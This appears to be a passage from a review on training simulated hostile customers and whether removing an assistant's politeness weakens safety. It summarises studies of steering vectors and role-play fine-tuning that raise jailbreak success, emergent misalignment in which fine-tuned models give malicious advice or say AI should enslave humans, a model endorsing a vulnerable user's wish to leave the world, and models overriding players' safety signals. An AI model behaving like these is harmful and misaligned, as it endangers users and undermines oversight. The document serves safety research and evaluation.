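Most specialised simulators so far have been small, and small models tend to lose track of complicated instructions. The four that Zhou and colleagues tried on τ-bench matched people less well than many ordinary models did. UserLM's developers had to add rules to filter its output before using it on programming tasks. An airline whose simulated customers must remember a booking, a budget and three private facts may get better results from a strong model with a carefully written persona than from a specialised simulator. Results with larger fine-tuned simulators suggest this disadvantage will shrink.

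The records also cover few kinds of people. UserLM's records come from people who chose to use ChatGPT and wrote to it in English, and *Flipping the Dialogue* warns that people from different language backgrounds phrase the same request differently. Bafna and colleagues' respondents all live in or around one American city. An airline that trains a model on its chat logs will learn nothing about passengers who phone instead, who may well be older.

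Privacy also limits the data. *TRACER* removed names, contact details and addresses, which does a simulator little harm. It also filtered out inappropriate or potentially harmful content, and that kind of filtering can bring back the tone shift, just as careful editing removed resistance from public counselling records. If an airline deletes its most abusive chats before training, Dana will be more polite than the customers she represents. The airline could instead replace personal details with placeholders and keep the insults, provided its customers have agreed to this use of their messages and it checks how the insults affect the model's behaviour elsewhere.

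## Whether the shift can be removed without weakening safety

An airline that trains Dana on real insults wants her to use them on its customer-service agent during tests. It doesn't want her to keep insulting a human trainee who has asked her to stop, and it doesn't want the assistant that serves its real customers to learn to insult people. "Safety" can mean at least four things here.

| Meaning of safety | How a simulated Dana could fail |
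|---|---|
| Refusing dangerous requests | She explains how to make a weapon because someone asks her in the middle of the complaint |
| Not abusing real people | She keeps insulting a trainee who has asked her to stop |
| Keeping a role's bad conduct inside the role | The same model lies to customers when it works as the airline's assistant |
| Not supplying convincing fake people | A fraudster uses her to file hundreds of false refund claims |

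A model can pass one of these tests and fail another. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o to write computer code with security flaws. The resulting models typically still refused openly harmful requests but gave malicious advice in reply to innocent questions, which a test of refusals alone would have missed. Other models, which the researchers had trained to comply with harmful requests, did so without showing this wider misconduct.

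The danger of fake people is different because it grows as they become more realistic. A simulated customer who passes for a real one is useful to a fraudster, and a request for a plausible complaint looks harmless, so a refusal test would not catch this misuse. In *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, human judges judged the evolved customers to be human about as often as they did real people. Changing the model can do little to reduce this danger without making Dana less realistic, so protection has to come mainly from controlling who can use her.

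### Steering a model's tone

A language model represents the text it is processing as long lists of numbers, called activations. A *steering vector* is another such list, which a developer adds to the activations to push the model towards some trait:

new activations = old activations + α × v

The vector is v, and α sets how strongly it is applied. To find v, the developer runs the model on pairs of prompts that differ in the target trait, such as brevity, and averages the difference in activations. The model's weights stay the same.

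Brevity would make Dana more realistic, but steering the model toward it can also weaken refusals. Activations represent many concepts at once, so a vector for one trait can overlap with whatever makes the model refuse. Li and Kasneci (2026), in *Could Inference-Time Interventions Preserve Alignment?*, found that a vector for brevity raised the average success rate of harmful requests to Qwen2.5 7B from 24.5% to 32.5% across plain requests and six kinds of jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past refusals). Success on plain requests rose only from 2.4% to 4.6%, and one kind of jailbreak became less effective.

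Their remedy is to remove one component of the vector. If r is a direction of length 1, the corrected vector is

v* = v − (r · v) r

which they then rescale to the original length. They search for the r that best restores refusals of harmful requests, while limiting both the change to the intended trait and any rise in refusals of harmless requests. With the corrected brevity vector, Qwen's replies were just as short and the success rate of harmful requests fell to 12.2%, about half the rate without any steering.

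The main experiments used vectors for three other traits: willingness to accept correction, power-seeking, and confidence in the model's own abilities with text. The table shows the average success rate of harmful requests.

| | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Original vectors | 35.0% | 26.8% | 12.5% |
| Corrected vectors | 15.7% | 7.5% | 2.3% |

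The correction kept most of the intended effect, and sometimes strengthened it. This is good evidence that a change in behaviour can be separated from its harm to safety, though not cleanly. In one test on Llama, a vector found without the limit on refusals of harmless requests raised those refusals by 13 percentage points. A vector found without either limit raised them by 50 points, and the model lost the intended trait. Each vector also seems to need its own correction. Li and Kasneci averaged the directions they had learned for the three main traits and removed the result from a sycophancy vector, but the average success rate of harmful requests was still 4.7 points above the unsteered level, compared with 10.6 before.

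That sycophancy vector made the model more sycophantic, whereas Dana needs a push the other way. Pushing the models away from the three main traits mostly made the Qwen models safer but made Llama more vulnerable to several jailbreaks, so a developer can't assume that a less agreeable model will also refuse more. The experiments also measured whether the model showed the trait, not whether it sounded like a person.

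Developers can also use a vector during fine-tuning. In *preventative steering*, they add the vector for an unwanted trait so that training shifts the weights less toward that trait. They remove the vector afterward. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) audited this method in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* by fine-tuning three models on sycophantic data with vectors of different strengths. The strongest setting reduced sycophancy in all three, but the safety tests gave conflicting results about its side effects.

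On Qwen2.5 14B, one measure of successful attacks started and ended at 48%, a second fell from 67% to 61%, and compliance with unsafe requests on a third test rose from 42% to 59%. On Llama 3.1 8B, the first measure rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while the third fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. A developer who ran only one of these tests could have concluded either that safety had weakened or that it had not. Scores for general knowledge and coherence barely changed, so they did not reveal the changes in safety.

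Preventative steering against hallucination had a much larger effect. It cut the first measure from 72% to 4% on Qwen2.5 7B, although the model still hallucinated in most of its answers. The hallucination data seem to have damaged the models' refusals, so steering may mainly have prevented that damage. Tang and colleagues ran each setting only once, so the small changes from sycophancy steering are especially uncertain.

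### Moving away from the Assistant

Playing Dana changes many traits at once. *The Assistant Axis* measures how far a role takes a model from its default character. The researchers had three open models play 275 roles, then subtracted the models' average activations in those roles from their activations as the ordinary Assistant. The traits closest to the Assistant's default included "calm", "patient" and "diplomatic", depending on the model. The furthest included "petty", "flippant" and "sarcastic". An irritable Dana is therefore probably some way from the default.

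To test whether distance from the Assistant affects safety, the researchers gave a model a role and an unrelated question, then asked a harmful question in the next turn, using 2,750 openings and 440 harmful questions. The further the opening had moved the model from the Assistant, the more often it answered harmfully. The correlations were between 0.39 and 0.52, so distance accounted for roughly 15–27% of the variation between openings. Models close to the Assistant very rarely gave harmful answers.

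The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the Assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. Distance from the Assistant therefore seems to make harmful answers possible but not inevitable, so a model may be able to simulate an annoyed passenger without becoming harmful.

However, agreeableness and harmlessness seem to share part of this direction. When the researchers pushed base models towards the Assistant end, the models more often completed "I would describe myself as" with words such as "friendly" and "kind". Pushing tuned models the same way made them more resistant to jailbreaks. A developer who tries to remove Dana's courtesy by pushing her away from the Assistant may therefore weaken her refusals too. She may still not sound like a passenger, since strong pushes away from the Assistant often produced mystical or theatrical prose.

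The paper's remedy, *activation capping*, stops the model's activations from moving too far along this direction and otherwise leaves them unchanged. It cut harmful answers to persona-based jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of instruction-following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. In one example, a capped Qwen 3 32B still agreed to play a broker of inside information, but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. None of those tests measures how well the model imitates a person, and a cap might keep Dana from losing her temper as well as from helping a criminal.

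Models also drifted from the Assistant persona when they had not been asked to play a role, especially in conversations where another model played an emotionally vulnerable user. In one such conversation, Llama 3.3 70B eventually endorsed the user's wish to leave the world behind. It did harm by going along with the user, which a test for hostility would not catch.

### When bad conduct spreads

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code. About 20% of its answers to a set of unrelated questions were then what they call misaligned, including claims that AI should enslave humans. The original model gave no such answers, while the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, gave them about 50% of the time. They call this spread from a narrow task *emergent misalignment*.

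"Emergent Misalignment" reports a control experiment in which models were trained on the same insecure code as in the main experiment, but with a user asking for it, for instance for teaching purposes. The bad conduct no longer spread to other topics. The paper suggests that the assistant's apparent intent matters as well as the content of its replies. If this holds for insults, an airline training a model to simulate hostile customers should present each hostile message as something a customer wrote, or as the answer to a request to play one. An unexplained insult in the assistant's own voice would be closer to the insecure code that nobody had asked for. This recommendation extrapolates from code to conversation.

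Starting from a base model doesn't remove the risk of emergent misalignment. Base versions of Qwen2.5-Coder 32B also developed it, possibly at a higher rate, although insecure code and misaligned answers were hard to tell apart in that test. Misaligned answers were also more common when the question was formatted like the training data. A developer should therefore test a simulator with questions formatted like its training chats as well as ordinary ones.

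Even a few abusive chats among many polite ones may harm a model that an airline trains on them. Gulati and Raval (2026), in *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, tested mixtures of harmful and benign data on Gemma 3 4B, a small model that handles images and text. The harmful examples contained racist stereotypes about people in photographs. On unrelated images, the model's misalignment score was 1 out of 100 before training, 39 after training on 10% harmful data, and 71 after training on harmful data alone. These scores are for the worst of three answers to each question. The 10% result needs checking, because the paper gives exactly the same figure, 39.12 ± 1.51, for a different experiment that used only harmful data. Further training on benign data reduced the misalignment more than steering did, but neither removed it completely.

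Those examples presented prejudice as the assistant's own opinion. Training for role-play is closer to Dana's case. Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested it in *Beware of Your Po!* by fine-tuning a separate copy of Llama 3 8B for each of 95 characters. The average role-play score rose from 19.6 to 27.3, while the share of harmful requests that the models refused fell from 98.5% to 74.8%.

Refusals fell most for villains. The model playing Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, refused only 23.5% of harmful requests, compared with 88.9% for Stephen Hawking and 94.0% for Queen Catherine. Even the gentler characters refused somewhat less often than the original model. An angry passenger is presumably closer to Queen Catherine than to Freddy Krueger, but the study doesn't include ordinary people with a grievance.

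Zhao and colleagues then tried to keep the role-play gains without the loss of safety. For each character, their method identifies training examples that resemble an unsafe model's replies more than the character's, and keeps the new model close to the original on those examples. The table shows averages over ten characters. The last row shows a rival method, which adjusts the ordinary fine-tuned model's choice of words as it writes, without changing the model itself.

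| Llama 3 8B | Role-play score | Harmful requests refused | Jailbreaks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 21.5 | 95.1% | 78.8% |
| Ordinary role-play training | 26.6 | 73.0% | 46.1% |
| Safety-aware role-play training | 26.9 | 87.1% | 62.5% |
| Ordinary training, adjusted while writing | 23.7 | 94.5% | 72.2% |

Safety-aware training kept the whole gain in role-play and recovered about two-thirds of the lost refusals of plain harmful requests, but only half of the lost resistance to jailbreaks. The adjustment made while the model writes recovered nearly all the lost refusals of plain harmful requests but gave up more than half the role-play gain. On Qwen2.5 7B, safety-aware training recovered over 80% of the lost refusals of plain harmful requests, so how much safety is still lost depends on the model.

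Resistance to jailbreaks can also improve for the wrong reason. It rose slightly in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 2 after ordinary role-play training, and Zhao and colleagues suggest this was because the models had become worse at understanding disguised requests.

The role-play score is a weak measure of fidelity. It measures how closely a reply's wording matches a reference answer, so it can't show whether a character reacts believably or whether simulated angry customers would differ from one another. The experiment shows that safety training and a character's style can coexist, but not that the character is as realistic as it would be without the safety training.

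### Less warm doesn't have to mean less safe

Much of the tone shift consists of warmth and agreement, and the evidence on removing these is more favourable. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer style while keeping their content the same. They fine-tuned five models on the rewritten replies and tested them on trivia, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medical questions.

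Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, less than the 10 to 30 points given in the abstract. The gap between warm and original models was 11.9 points when the user also expressed sadness, and 11 points when the user suggested a wrong answer. In an example from the University of Oxford's *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, someone asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina. The original model answered that he killed himself in Berlin. The warm one invited the user to "dive into this intriguing piece of history together" and said declassified documents supported the idea of an escape.

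The researchers also trained three of the models on colder versions of the same replies, which were direct, concise and emotionally neutral. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower. Fine-tuning itself therefore can't explain the warm models' mistakes, and a developer can evidently make a model less warm without making it much less accurate.

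Ibrahim and colleagues found that warm and original models refused harmful requests at similar rates, so training for warmth changed tone without much change in refusals. They don't report refusals for cold models, so their study can't show that a cold model refuses as reliably. They also deliberately included refusals among the replies they rewrote, to avoid training the models out of refusing. A company that collects only complaint chats wouldn't have that protection unless it added such examples.

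A simulated customer can be cold without being hostile. To play a Dana who types "Wrong reservation" and gives her booking reference without a greeting, a model needs only the cold style. Playing a Dana who threatens the agent requires something these models never learned, and the evidence about villains and insecure code is more relevant to that case. People playing customers on τ-bench showed impatience mostly through short messages, so a developer could correct a good part of the shift before adding any abuse.

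### Three ways to build Dana

The simplest design is one model that switches roles. The airline's ordinary assistant becomes Dana when instructed to, then goes back to being an assistant. The developer doesn't change the model's weights, so nothing can spread through training. But the instructions have to produce realistic hostility and restrain it at the same time.

*RoleFUZZER* (Ghate, Saxon and colleagues, 2026) tested both requirements in one role. Models played an antagonist in a game under four rules: stay menacing, stay in character, keep the intensity suitable for the genre, and respect any signal from the player that the scene has gone too far. A simulated player put pressure on these rules over eight turns, and a judge model scored every reply on all four. The open-weight models, Qwen3 32B and Gemma 4 31B, overrode the player's safety signals, whereas Claude Haiku 4.5 broke character,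 a failure of fidelity rather than safety.

Across the five roles Ghate and colleagues tested, which also included a tutor and a financial adviser, failures were concentrated where the rules required the model to withhold help the user asked for. Dana has to do much the same when she withholds her booking reference, and so does a therapy client who isn't ready to talk. The test measured whether the models followed a written role and did not compare them with human actors. Its players were also simulated, so real players might apply pressure that the test missed.

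In a second design, the airline fine-tunes a separate copy of a model to play customers and lets only its testers use it. Whatever the copy learns from abusive chats stays out of the assistant's weights, as long as nobody trains the assistant to imitate the copy. Restricting access also gives some protection against fraud. If Dana talks only to another AI system, her abuse reaches no real person, and an occasional failure to refuse matters less. These advantages disappear if the model leaks or the airline starts using it with trainees.

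The 95 character models come closest to a test of this design, because each was a separate copy and the researchers measured both role-play and refusals, though they didn't test access controls. The results for simulators trained on human data, such as UserLM and ResistClient, are mainly about realism and usefulness, and don't establish how those models respond to dangerous requests.

The third design changes the preference data. When the request is to play Dana, an angry customer, raters choose the reply that plays her more faithfully. In ordinary conversations, they still choose helpful and civil replies. Of the three designs, this one addresses the cause of the shift most directly. It also fits the persona selection account and the control experiment in which training on insecure code that users had requested didn't lead to bad conduct elsewhere. But that experiment trained the model to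 imitate code, so it supports the design only indirectly. If raters usually pick the angrier Dana, training could also turn her into a caricature, and the developer would still have to check that she stops when asked.

| Design | Evidence on fidelity | Evidence on safety | Still to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, switchable role | Keeping to a written role, in Ghate and colleagues | Respect for a player's safety signals, in the same test | Match with real people, effect on later tasks |
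| Separate simulator, restricted access | Role-play scores for separate character models, in Zhao and colleagues | Refusals by the same models | Match with real people, access controls, use in fraud |
| Preference data that rewards acting | Indirect | Indirect | Both, on the same trained model |

The first two designs have some evidence on both fidelity and safety, but neither study compared its characters with real people. An airline could partly fill this gap by testing its own Dana. It would compare her messages and decisions with those of real customers, then give her harmful requests both in and out of character, using more than one refusal test. A trainee would also ask her to stop, after which the airline would give the same model ordinary customer-service work to see whether any rudeness or dishonesty remained. Running the same checks on the uncorrected model would show which problems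 the correction had caused. To test for fraud, the airline's own fraud team would separately try to tell Dana's refund claims from real ones.
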